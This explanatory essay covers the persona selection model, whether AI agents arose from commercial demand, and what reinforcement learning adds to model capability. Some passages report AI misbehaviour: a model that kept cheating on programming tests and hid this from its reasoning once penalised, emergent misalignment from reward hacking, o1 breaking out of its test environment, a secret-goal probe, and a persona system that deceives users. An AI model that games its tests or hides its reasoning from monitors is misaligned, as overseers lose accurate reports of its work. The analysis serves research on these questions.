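### A theory of the Assistant

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic combine such results into the persona selection model. In this account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining. Post-training, which is everything developers do after that, refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Under this theory, one can predict the effect of a training example by considering what kind of character would give that answer to that request.

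The theory also explains some odd behaviour. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model named making paperclips as the goal, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They considered it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged that goal, and thought the model had drawn on stories about AI. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in the activations that marks a model's identity as an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the models' pretrained versions, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

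One test had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message instead of writing the Assistant's reply. In the message, the user said they would flip a coin to decide which task to assign. Heads meant a probability question, among the model's most preferred tasks, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water, among its least preferred. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions, which used different tasks and swapped the sides of the coin. The pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

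That result contradicts a strict simulator view, in which the Assistant's preferences affect only what the Assistant writes. The researchers offer three explanations. The model itself may have acquired preferences, it may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may have leaked into every character. The test does not distinguish between them.

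Outside conversations, language models write much as they did before post-training. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of a conversation, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued the file. This would be strange behavior for a model that pursued a goal of its own everywhere.

Post-trained models are also less flexible imitators than the essay would suggest. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared people and models on a task in which they choose their own goals, including a version whose prompt told the models to act as human participants. The instruction had minimal effects, which varied by model and measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed most, but it overshot and became less repetitive than the people. A pure simulator should respond strongly to the instruction if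 it knows how people behave in the task. The result alone doesn't show that post-training caused the rigidity, because a pretrained model might also imitate these choices badly.

### Imitating a grandmaster and playing to win

A 2025 series on the forum LessWrong that begins with *Agents, Tools, and Simulators* makes the main case against treating today's models as simulators. In its chess example, developers could train a network either to imitate a grandmaster's moves or, by reinforcement learning, to win. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was trained the second way, by playing against itself. Both networks would play as if they wanted to win, but the imitator would copy the grandmaster's mistakes, while the network trained to win would look for a winning move in every position.

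Suppose that in one very difficult position the grandmaster plays a sound move about 70% of the time, a blunder 30% of the time and, once in 10,000 games, a strange move that is the best one available. The sound move wins 90% of the time, the blunder 20% and the strange move 95%. Prediction loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the grandmaster's, so a perfect imitator also blunders 30% of the time. A model rewarded only for winning does best by always playing the strange move.

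Reinforcement learning on a language model can produce anything between the two, because it starts from a predictor. Developers can penalise the model for moving away from what it learned in pretraining, so that training maximises

E[*R*(τ)] − β × KL(*p*, *p*₀).

As before, *R*(τ) is the score for an attempt τ and E is an average over attempts. *p*₀ is the pretrained model, *p* is the model after reinforcement learning, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the probabilities in *p* have moved from those in *p*₀. The number β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible *p* is

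*p*(τ) = *p*₀(τ) × exp(*R*(τ)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. With β = 1 this has the same form as Bayes's rule, the standard way to revise probabilities in the light of evidence, so the score acts as evidence about which attempt to expect. janus noted soon after the essay that reinforcement learning of this kind is compatible with the simulator view, but that Anthropic had published a β of 0.001, which amounts to counting the same evidence 1,000 times.

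| Training | Sound move | Blunder | Strange move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 70% | 30% | 0.01% |
| β = 1 | 82% | 18% | 0.01% |
| β = 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| β = 0.01 | 98% | almost 0% | 2% |
| β = 0.001 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

With a β of 0.1, the model resembles a grandmaster who rarely blunders, and with 0.001 it plays a move that the grandmaster almost never would. The table shows where training would end if it ran to completion. Developers stop well before that, as janus also noted, so the result depends on the path of training as well as on β. Still, the calculation suggests that "simulator" and "agent" can describe two ends of one scale, and that the strength of the training determines where a model falls on it.

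The series argues that language models trained by reinforcement learning now behave more like agents that use a simulator's output. It imagines a simulated chess grandmaster advising an alien that only wants to win. At first the alien plays whatever the grandmaster recommends. Then it asks for reasons and notices where imitating a grandmaster well differs from winning, and eventually it relies on the grandmaster only for how the pieces move. The series speculates that the "alien" part of a real network would be mostly in its later layers, since late training should change those most. A brief check on small models supported some of this, but the early layers changed too.

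The series' best evidence is an experiment by OpenAI researchers on a model that learned to cheat on programming tests and openly described the cheating in its reasoning. When training also penalised such reasoning, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it there. The series argues that this is hard to explain as the simulation of a character, because most fictional programmers just do the job. That argument seems hasty, since novels and news reports often describe people who cheat and hide it. The experiment does show that the score determined which behaviour survived training.

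Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, argues that people should expect an AI to have motives that make it behave in ways that lead training to select those same motives. Both a wish to do careful work and a wish for high scores could fit this description.

Marks and two colleagues at Anthropic accept that agency can arise without any character. Networks that started with random weights learned superhuman chess and Go from reinforcement learning alone, with no human text to take characters from. But a language model can already simulate many agents, and they expect further training to reuse these, as evolution adapted one forelimb into arms, wings and flippers. The evidence on how much post-training adds is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes uncommon in their pretraining text, whereas Donoway and colleagues found that small models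 seemed to acquire new abilities from training on difficult chess puzzles. Developers expanded post-training substantially in 2025, and the intuitive impression of Marks and colleagues is that their theory did not become a worse guide afterwards. They expect much larger post-training to leave more room for other kinds of agency.

### One hardened character

A middle position, which readers of the LessWrong series also suggested, is that goals still belong to a character, as janus thought, but reinforcement learning selects one character and strengthens it until prompts seldom displace it. This fits the coin-flip test, where the Assistant's preferences spread into a user's words, and the weak effect of instructions to act as a human participant. It also allows for narrow fine-tuning to shift the whole character at once.

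The effect may extend to reinforcement learning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that emergent misalignment arose from reward hacking during the kind of reinforcement learning developers use for their products. In reward hacking, a model gets high scores through tricks.

Whether a heavily trained character is still a character is partly a question of wording. In the discussion of *The persona selection model*, one reader predicted that agency training would gradually distort the Assistant's identity until the distinction between the Assistant and the model broke down. For example, the Assistant might come to count a convenient falsehood as honest, or pursue resources for their own sake after first using them to be helpful. A defender of the theory asked whether this meant that a descendant of the Assistant would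 remain but would not resemble any character in the pretraining text, and the reader agreed.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* takes that argument further. It grants that persona selection roughly describes present models, but points out that their training text contains no real superintelligence to imitate. Reinforcement learning would have to extend the character into new situations, through a process unlike human growth. One reader replied that a model doesn't change character when it becomes superintelligent, so the motives strengthened throughout post-training should mostly persist. The two disagree about whether a character's values stay fixed as its abilities grow, and evidence from present models cannot settle that.

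Experiments on present models could help distinguish the hardened character from the agent that uses a simulator. They would compare the same model before and after long reinforcement learning on tasks, and change the character while keeping the opportunity to score well. Ordinary performance can't distinguish the two. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that nearly identical behaviour in training can come from motives that lead to very different results in deployment.

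| What the researchers do | Simulator | Hardened character | Agent that uses a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a character with a different aim | Aim changes | Aim mostly stays | Aim mostly stays |
| Replace the character's directions in the activations | Aim changes | Aim changes | Manner changes, aim stays |
| Offer a high-scoring step that no familiar character would take | Depends on the prompt | Usually declines it | Takes it |

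The second row matters most. Suppose the shop's agent has learned to make tests pass any way it can. If replacing a corner-cutting character with a scrupulous one stops the tricks, the aim was part of the character. If the agent becomes more polite and apologetic but still uses tricks, the aim lies elsewhere in the model.

The researchers would have to look across many answers, because a model might achieve an aim by switching characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to have Alice lie, or it could bring in Bob whenever the Olympics come up, in which case Bob's answers would all be honest but the system as a whole would still deceive its users.

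The experiments on persona directions come close to this test, but they used fine-tuning on examples, not reinforcement learning over hundreds of steps. For now the middle position fits the evidence on chat assistants best, and the case for the agent reading is stronger for models trained most heavily by score. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* judged in 2026 that misalignment in AI systems was still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembled an aim of performing well in training and tests. If that aim is independent of the character, giving an agent a better personality will not remove it.

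## Did commercial demand bring agents about?

Training models on long tasks takes a great deal of computing, so developers must have expected something in return. Jaan Tallinn and Gwern had argued years earlier that agents get built because of economic pull, meaning that users and competing companies gain when they let AI act for them as well as advise them.

If commercial demand brought agents about, people should have tried to turn models into agents before developers offered any. Customers should also pay more for a system that acts than for one that advises, and keep paying after the novelty wears off. Developers should name demand as their reason for building agents, though this is the weakest evidence, since every company likes to say that customers want its products. Sales of agents can't settle the question alone, because a company that wanted agents for some other reason would sell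 them too. It would count against the claim if developers had launched agents first and customers had mostly ignored them.

### People who did not wait for a product

In June 2020 OpenAI began letting outside programmers use its language model GPT-3. Gwern recalls that within a few weeks someone had connected it to a command line, a text interface for controlling a computer, and tried to make it work on its own. Soon afterwards, Google's LaMDA and similar models gained access to the live internet. A start-up called Adept set out solely to turn such models into agents. OpenAI then gave ChatGPT plugins, which connected it to other companies' software, and a computer on which to run code. Gwern considered all this exactly what the economic argument had predicted.

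Gwern was answering a critic who found the same models surprisingly passive. The models responded to a request and then stopped, and the critic complained that theorists of AI risk had not predicted that systems so intelligent would show so little initiative. The critic had a point, since intelligence evidently doesn't come with a drive to act. But economic pull is about what people want from a model, and when a model stops after every answer, people have a reason to write a loop that prompts it again.

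The hobbyists who built AutoGPT in 2023 connected a language model to software that acted on its outputs. Their agents worked badly, so the results can't have been the attraction. These experiments count against Karnofsky's view that no reasonable person would be tempted to connect a tool to something that acts. But they cost little to try, and they don't show that companies would pay for agents.

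Office workers later did something similar with a finished product, OpenAI's Codex, which was built for programmers. By June 2026, about 20% of its more than 5 million weekly users were knowledge workers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). They used it mainly to produce things like reports and spreadsheets, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. This wasn't entirely spontaneous, since OpenAI was clearly courting office workers. By then, one click was enough to set up a daily briefing on the user's calendar and unread email, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026).

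### What the agent products earn

Anthropic has published the most about its finances, because on 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company submits before selling shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that the company took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as a year earlier. Only part of this comes from agents, because the figure covers the whole company, including subscriptions to the chat assistant and fees from businesses that build Claude into their own products.

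Splitting the total by type of payment doesn't isolate the agents either. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, including $13.1 billion from usage fees, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* (2026). Customers pay these fees based on how much work Claude does, but that work need not involve agents. A retailer whose customer-service program only answers questions can pay by usage too, while a programmer may use Claude Code on a fixed subscription.

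In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Code, its coding agent, had run-rate revenue of over $2.5 billion, more than double the level at the start of the year. A run rate is a projection, typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). Willison also lists company-wide run rates of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14 billion in February. Claude Code therefore accounted for about 18% of the February total and at least a quarter of the growth since the new year. The 18% leaves out agents that other companies build on Claude, so the share for all agents must have been higher, but nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much.

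Amplifying (2026), which tracks coding tools, notes that OpenAI does not report Codex revenue separately from its other products. The only figures available are OpenAI's own counts of users and usage.

| Product | Company's figure | Date | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Run-rate revenue above $2.5 billion | February 2026 | Unaudited projection |
| Codex | More than 5 million weekly users, over six times the number in February | June 2026 | Unaudited; counts use, not payment |
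| Codex among OpenAI's staff | Median use up 13 to 56 times since November 2025, depending on department | June 2026 | Unaudited; the users work for the developer |
| Claude Cowork, an agent for office work | Faster adoption than Claude Code at the same age | October 2026 | Compares two early stages |

*How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of agents by OpenAI's staff rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. OpenAI measured use by the amount of text the agents produced. Because an agent writes something at every step, employees who move from a chat window to an agent will generate far more text even if they finish no more work. They also don't pay for the agents they use. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how much the switch from chatbots to agents was worth, though they are good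 evidence that staff made it.

### Does action sell for more than advice?

In the third quarter of 2026, people on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo's article on the company's filing, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese-language analysis, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). That would be up to $1,500 a month.

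The comparison is between the heaviest users of one product and the average user of others. If five of every 100 Claude Code users spent $1,500 each and the other 95 spent nothing, the average would be $75, the same as for people who don't use Claude Code. The 95 surely spend something, so the true average is higher, but it can't be calculated from the two published figures. People without Claude Code may also use Cowork, which operates programs and carries out tasks, so their $75 may not be spent on advice alone.

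Agents also cost more because they take more steps. A model that answers a question writes one reply, whereas an agent may need several hundred steps to finish a repair, and the customer pays for each. A large bill therefore reflects how much computing an agent used, and it becomes evidence of demand when customers keep buying after seeing it, as many have. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). Existing customers were therefore spending roughly nine times what they had spent a year earlier. The calculation excludes individuals on fixed-price plans.

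The growth extended beyond a few buyers. The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in the previous 12 months rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, although the five largest still supplied about a quarter of revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法* (2026) reports that over half of these large customers now use both Anthropic's developer platform and its own applications, such as Claude Code, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. Many businesses that first bought access to a model seem to have later bought an agent.

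In June Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described corporate resistance to AI bills and quoted one critic who thought some free models were as good "without the price tag". Anthropic's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in both the first and second quarters, but it grew by 45% in the third, which is still very fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period in which users disliked several Claude models and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. If he is right, most of the customers who left went to another company's agents.

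### The reasons developers gave

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states that developers make AI agentic because users want it and investors are excited about it. The page cites a January 2025 blog post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, along with Microsoft's talk of an "age of AI agents" and agents that Google announced at its own conference. These announcements all come from sellers. They are good evidence that companies planned to build agents and that investors welcomed those plans, but they contain little about what users had asked for.

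Anthropic gives a similar account. It attributes its growth to rising demand and to products that perform complex tasks, and says it aims to move beyond conversation to systems that carry out professional work independently. A company about to sell shares would probably say this regardless, so the order of events is more informative. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained its models for coding early, which drew a steady stream of business customers. If so, the ability came before much of the demand, and the money that followed gave Anthropic a reason to continue.

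Metered pricing also gives developers their own reason to promote agents, even to customers who would be content with a chat window, because a customer who hands over a 300-step job pays more than one who asks a question. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat assistant, so that a question can lead into a long task in the same conversation. This is convenient for users and profitable for Anthropic, and we can't tell from the decision alone which mattered more.

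### Where demand fell short

Altman's forecast for 2025 did badly outside programming. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls that OpenAI's product chief had expected ChatGPT to fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms, and that Salesforce's chief executive had predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Neither happened that year. In one of Newport's examples, ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the industry had made too many such predictions and that "Decade of the Agent" was more accurate.

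Newport was right about 2025, but the evidence has changed since. He wrote that no equivalent of Claude Code had appeared for other kinds of work, and Anthropic released a preview of Cowork that same January. One of his readers had changed their mind because of OpenClaw, an agent released in November 2025 that people could run on their own small computers. Karpathy, who has since joined Anthropic, later said he had been in a "state of AI psychosis" since December over what agents could do. Newport's account also fits Gwern's version of economic pull, which predicted that buyers would prefer agents unless they were considerably worse. In 2025 office agents were considerably worse, and buyers mostly did not adopt them. The condition makes the forecast reasonable but also hard to refute, since anyone can blame a product's failure on its quality.

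None of the spending figures measures whether agents made their buyers more profitable. The Tribune reports that Anthropic warns in its filing that customers could cut their spending or switch to cheaper or open-source models. Companies routinely list such risks when they sell shares, so the warning is weak evidence that customers are disappointed.

Economic pull does not require higher profits, though. If two online shops both use agents to halve the cost of software repairs and then cut their prices to compete, neither earns more than before, but either would lose customers if it gave up its agents. This is the kind of competitive pressure Tallinn had in mind, and shoppers would get the savings. Rising spending could also be a fashion, with firms adopting agents because their rivals do. Fashion would be the better explanation if firms dropped agents when budgets tightened, whereas evidence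 that firms lose business without them would point to competitive pressure.

Agents also create work for their users. Axios reports that some heavy users say supervising several at once leaves them mentally exhausted. That could deter buyers, or give them a reason to have agents do some of the supervision too.

### Other reasons to build agents

Demand from paying customers may have been only one of several reasons developers built agents. Each of the other possible reasons implies something different about which agents they would build and who would use them.

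| Explanation | Agents it leads one to expect | Heaviest users |
|---|---|---|
| Customers want work done (economic pull) | Agents for any job that people will pay to hand over | Customers who keep paying |
| Developers wanted general agents anyway (supply push) | General agents, launched whether or not they sell | People drawn in by publicity and free access |
| Developers want to automate AI research | Agents for coding and experiments | The developers' own staff |
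| Code is easy to score | Agents for work that a program can check | Programmers |

History supports the supply-push explanation. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined its goal, artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI adopted that goal before it had a language model worth selling, so demand for chat assistants can't have inspired it. Companies also released some agents in 2025 before they worked well, which looks more like following a plan than responding to customers. Developers now have large bills to pay, too. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, for example, come to about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, so it needs customers who will use a lot of computing.

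However, publicity alone does not explain the sales. Anthropic spent $147 million on advertising in 2025, about 3% of its revenue, though this understates its promotion because it also treats the cost of serving free users as a marketing expense. But free access and advertising can persuade people to try an agent much more easily than they can persuade businesses to spend nine times as much a year later. Supply push explains the timing of the launches better than it explains which products kept their customers.

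The wish to automate AI research is harder to separate from demand. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as a plan to "close the loop" by using AI to improve AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in an amended filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026. Since April, the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. Anthropic doesn't pay those prices for its own use, so the comparison exaggerates the cost. Still, a company that relies on a coding agent this much would probably have built one even without customers.

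Among the four departments for which OpenAI gave figures, research also had the largest rise in Codex use. The motive to automate research does not involve paying customers, but it partly overlaps with the economic explanation. Tallinn expected competition between AI developers to shorten the time their systems spent waiting for people, and a developer that automates its research because it fears losing to others is under the same pressure.

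Agents for office work help to distinguish commercial demand from developers' interest in AI research. A system that files expenses or prepares a spreadsheet contributes little to AI research, except through the revenue it brings in. If developers had cared only about research, they would have had little reason to build Cowork or to adapt Codex for people who don't write code. They did both, and the number of users grew, so at least part of the development responded to customer demand.

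Programming came first because AI developers can score code more easily than a marketing plan. This fits the results of 2025, when coding agents succeeded and office agents struggled. One reader of Newport's essay also gave a commercial reason, arguing that coding agents offer savings to the executives who buy software, whereas an agent that books flights mostly benefits consumers and junior staff.

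Ease of scoring can't be the whole explanation, because chess and competition mathematics are at least as easy to check as code, and neither became a comparable business. It determined which abilities developers could train, and customer demand then determined which of those were worth selling. Ease of scoring, customer demand and the wish to automate research would all have led developers to build coding agents, so the success of those agents is very weak evidence of which mattered most.

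*Aren't AIs just tools?* suggests that models also become more driven, and behave more like agents, because developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. Such behaviour may well emerge without anyone asking for it. But a model can't edit a company's files or use a browser until somebody builds a scaffold and grants it access. Developers did that on purpose, so training doesn't explain why companies sell agents.

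The economic pull argument correctly predicted that people would want and pay for programming agents. It was partly right about office work, where adoption was weak in 2025 and grew quickly in 2026, but the benefits remain uncertain. The evidence does not establish that demand made developers start building agents, because several of them had other reasons from the beginning. There is much better evidence that demand made them continue and determined where they expanded.

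### Do customers want general agents?

Drexler doubted only the value of a single self-modifying system that has every ability and pursues goals in the world, so sales of agents for bounded jobs fit his model.

The direction of the market fits Drexler's prediction less well. According to 华尔街见闻, Anthropic divides AI products into three generations: chatbots, "copilots" built into a single application, and "virtual collaborators" that accept a goal and work on it for a long time. The middle generation is the closest to Drexler's specialised services, and Anthropic says the industry has moved past it. This is a sales pitch, but customers' behaviour partly supports it. People used Codex for reports and spreadsheets as well as programming, when they could have looked for a separate product for each.

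Convenience probably accounts for much of this. Suppose the online shop's manager has an agent repair the tax fault, then wants a list of overcharged customers and a draft apology. The agent already has access to the files and has notes on what went wrong, whereas three separate services would each need permission and an explanation. Drexler expected a system to match each request with a suitable service, which could spare the manager from dealing with the services separately, but customers so far seem happy to buy one product that does many things.

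Customers have shown much less interest in the rest of what Drexler doubted. The manager still chooses each job, and the agent's underlying model does not change as it works. None of the published figures covers customers who gave one system every job and let it decide what to do next. This is weak support for Drexler, because companies have hardly offered such a system and customers have had little chance to reject it. His claim about value held in part. Customers wanted a system with many abilities, but there is no sign yet that they want one that decides for itself what to do.

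The strongest commercial case for going further comes from AI developers. If Anthropic is right that it must use AI to build better AI or lose to its rivals, a system that helps design its successors would be very valuable to at least one kind of buyer. Drexler expected AI research to be automated and thought that services could do it, but a company racing its rivals has no particular reason to prefer services if a single general agent can automate the research sooner.

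## Can an AI that does not act match one that does?

A company racing to automate its own research would prefer a general agent if the agent got there sooner, and Gwern had a reason to expect that it would. Besides its economic argument, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, so a company that kept its AI as a tool would have a less capable system as well as losing time. If Gwern is right, people who call for capable AI that never acts would have to accept a weaker AI.

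### What counts as acting

An AI that repairs the shop's double tax charge can act in three senses. It chooses what to compute when it rechecks the discount-code calculation instead of accepting its first answer. It chooses what to look up when it opens one file out of thousands or searches the web for a tax rule. It changes the outside world when it deploys code that changes what customers pay. Only deployment takes a decision away from the programmer, since a chat assistant can reason at length and search the web, then display a fix and wait for the programmer to decide whether to deploy it.

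Most of Gwern's evidence concerns computing and data. The essay summarizes it with a series of image classifiers, each better than the last because it controls more. The classifiers gain the ability to choose where in a picture to concentrate, then which pictures to study, then which new ones to request or find on the web. Even a classifier with all these abilities only labels pictures for its user.

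Some actions are hard to classify as either looking something up or acting on the world. An agent that runs tests on an isolated copy of the shop changes files, but customers never see the result. As long as the isolation holds, this is closer to looking something up.

### The intelligence forklift

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, offered a rival view in 2023. He described a pretrained model as an "intelligence forklift" that supplies most of the capability, with a light adapter on top that turns it into a chatbot or an agent. He estimated that pretraining took 99.9% of the computing behind a model like GPT-3.5.

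Barak's reason was that models learn far faster from static text than from acting. If one attempt at the tax bug runs to 8,000 fragments of text, RL gives the model a single score after it finishes, while pretraining on a passage of that length gives it 8,000 corrections, one per fragment. He doubted that anyone could make trillions of adjustments to a model by having it act and wait for rewards.

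Barak accepted that people would build useful agents and need not approve every step. His claim was about where the intelligence comes from. One critic replied that training a network on many difficult tasks produces knowledge and agency together, and that a pure predictor is easy to turn into an agent anyway.

The 99.9% figure is now out of date for at least some models. RL was still a small part of total training cost when OpenAI made o1 and o3, according to *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. But in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the code editor company Cursor announced a coding model whose post-training used more computing than the pretraining of its base model. Cursor had scaled up RL twentyfold since the previous version. If post-training was nearly all RL, then within a few months RL went from using roughly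 a twentieth as much computing as pretraining to using roughly as much or more.

Two models later, the share was 85%, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. That figure covers all the training Cursor added to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so it includes some further pretraining. Cursor didn't have to pay for Kimi's original training, and a company training a model from scratch may divide its spending differently. The share also depends on whether it is measured in calculations or chip time, because RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. Epoch AI assumes that pretraining runs at 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL at 5 to 20%. At the midpoints, RL needs twice as many chip-hours for the same number of calculations, so if RL made up half of a model's training calculations, it would take 67% of the chip time.

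Barak's 99.9% figure can be wrong without undermining the more important half of his view, because the amount of computing spent is a poor measure of the ability gained. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the model did better after RL when Cursor had first lowered its pretraining loss, so improving the pretrained model still improved the agent.

### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

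To measure what RL adds, researchers compare a model with its base, the same model before RL. They often use pass@*k*, the share of problems on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Take an invented test of two problems, A and B:

| Model | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
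|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made the model far better on its first try, but it can no longer solve B at all. The base model solves both problems given enough tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The RL versions did better at small *k*, but the base models overtook them once each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

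Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one set. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one sound derivation. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, raised the score at every *k*. For small models at least, imitating good text expanded what they could do when RL did not, which is close to what Barak would predict.

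*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) traces this limit to the fact that RL learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) repeated the comparison on 20 released models whose bases had already learned to reason at length. Yang divided each gain into finishing before the text limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the base got wrong in all eight tries. After subtracting the reverse cases, the last part never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and only about five of them (3.5%) held up under further sampling or a reading of the answer.

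Much of the rest came from finishing within the limit, which accounted for 82% of the change in scores at tight limits of 4,000 and 8,000 fragments. Yang picked out problems on which the RL model did better at the 4,000 limit, then gave the base model 64,000 fragments. The base model's score rose from 44% to 80%, above the RL model's 68% at the 4,000 limit. The main physics set contained only problems that a related base model could sometimes solve, which limits how much new ability can appear, so Yang also tested 671 unfiltered problems.

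An experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, shows most clearly how little RL changes. They ran a base model and its RL version side by side on 120 problems from AIME, an American math competition. The base model wrote the text except where the two models' top choices for the next fragment differed, and there they used the RL model's choice. Only about 4% of the text came from the RL model.

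| Method | Problems solved at the first try |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the two differ | 14.7% |
| RL model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% |
| RL model | 19.3% |

The 4% of fragments borrowed from the RL model recovered about nine-tenths of the gain. Barak could point out that the base model wrote the other 96%. But the borrowed fragments changed what the base model wrote after them, and the answers grew from about 3,200 fragments to 6,200, nearly the RL model's length. Using the base model's own top choice at the same places helped much less, so RL had taught the model something about which fragment to choose there. Gwern could fairly call this learning to choose what to compute. The mixed system also solved more problems than the RL model when each had 256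 tries, 67.5% against 61.4%, though it had to run both models at every step.

The best evidence that RL can build something new comes from an artificial language. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network on rules for rewriting strings of letters, then rewarded it only for reducing a long string to the right final letter. The step-by-step solutions to the harder problems exceeded the 256-token limit, so the network needed shortcuts. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the base network solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none in the two hardest groups. The RL-trained network reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts.

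Since the researchers had written the rules, they could check every step. The network first got better at applying single rules, then learned to combine them into one step. For example, if "ae" reduces to "c" and "bc" reduces to "a", it learned to go straight from "bae" to "a". A network trained only to copy its own successful attempts improved faster at first, then stalled. Copying also preserved invalid steps that happened to occur in successful attempts. RL compared successes with failures on the same problem and made steps that were common in failures rarer. The researchers found similar shortcuts when they trained the language model Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits.

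These results are compatible. RL seems able to combine known steps into procedures that the base model almost never produces. But in the released models that Yue and Yang tested on ordinary exam problems, most of the gain came from using existing ability more reliably. The artificial tasks probably exaggerate the effect, because the researchers designed them so that only a shortcut would fit.

Reliability matters to an agent, however, because small errors add up over a long job. Pass@256 also overstates what the base model can do in practice, because someone has to pick the right answer out of 256. Hidden tests can identify it for a software repair on an isolated computer, but a company can't deploy 256 versions of a checkout to real customers to find the one that charges the right tax. A tool whose answers are easy to check can therefore draw on ability that an agent acting in the world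 cannot.

Most of this research also concerns problems that a model answers in one go. Yue and colleagues suggested that the lack of repeated interaction with an environment might explain why RL had added so little. Epoch AI holds that RL has enabled models to complete tasks, including many of METR's, that earlier models could not complete with any amount of extra computing at the time of use. It attributes this largely to models learning to make good use of longer outputs.

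### Thinking longer and looking things up

A chart that OpenAI published with o1 allows a rough comparison between training a model through action, by reinforcement learning (RL), and letting it compute for longer when it answers. Using 100 times as much computing to answer raised the model's score on competition mathematics from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it from about 33% to 66%. In *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, Toby Ord concludes that RL needs about 10,000 times as much computing to match the gain from 100 times as much computing at answer time.

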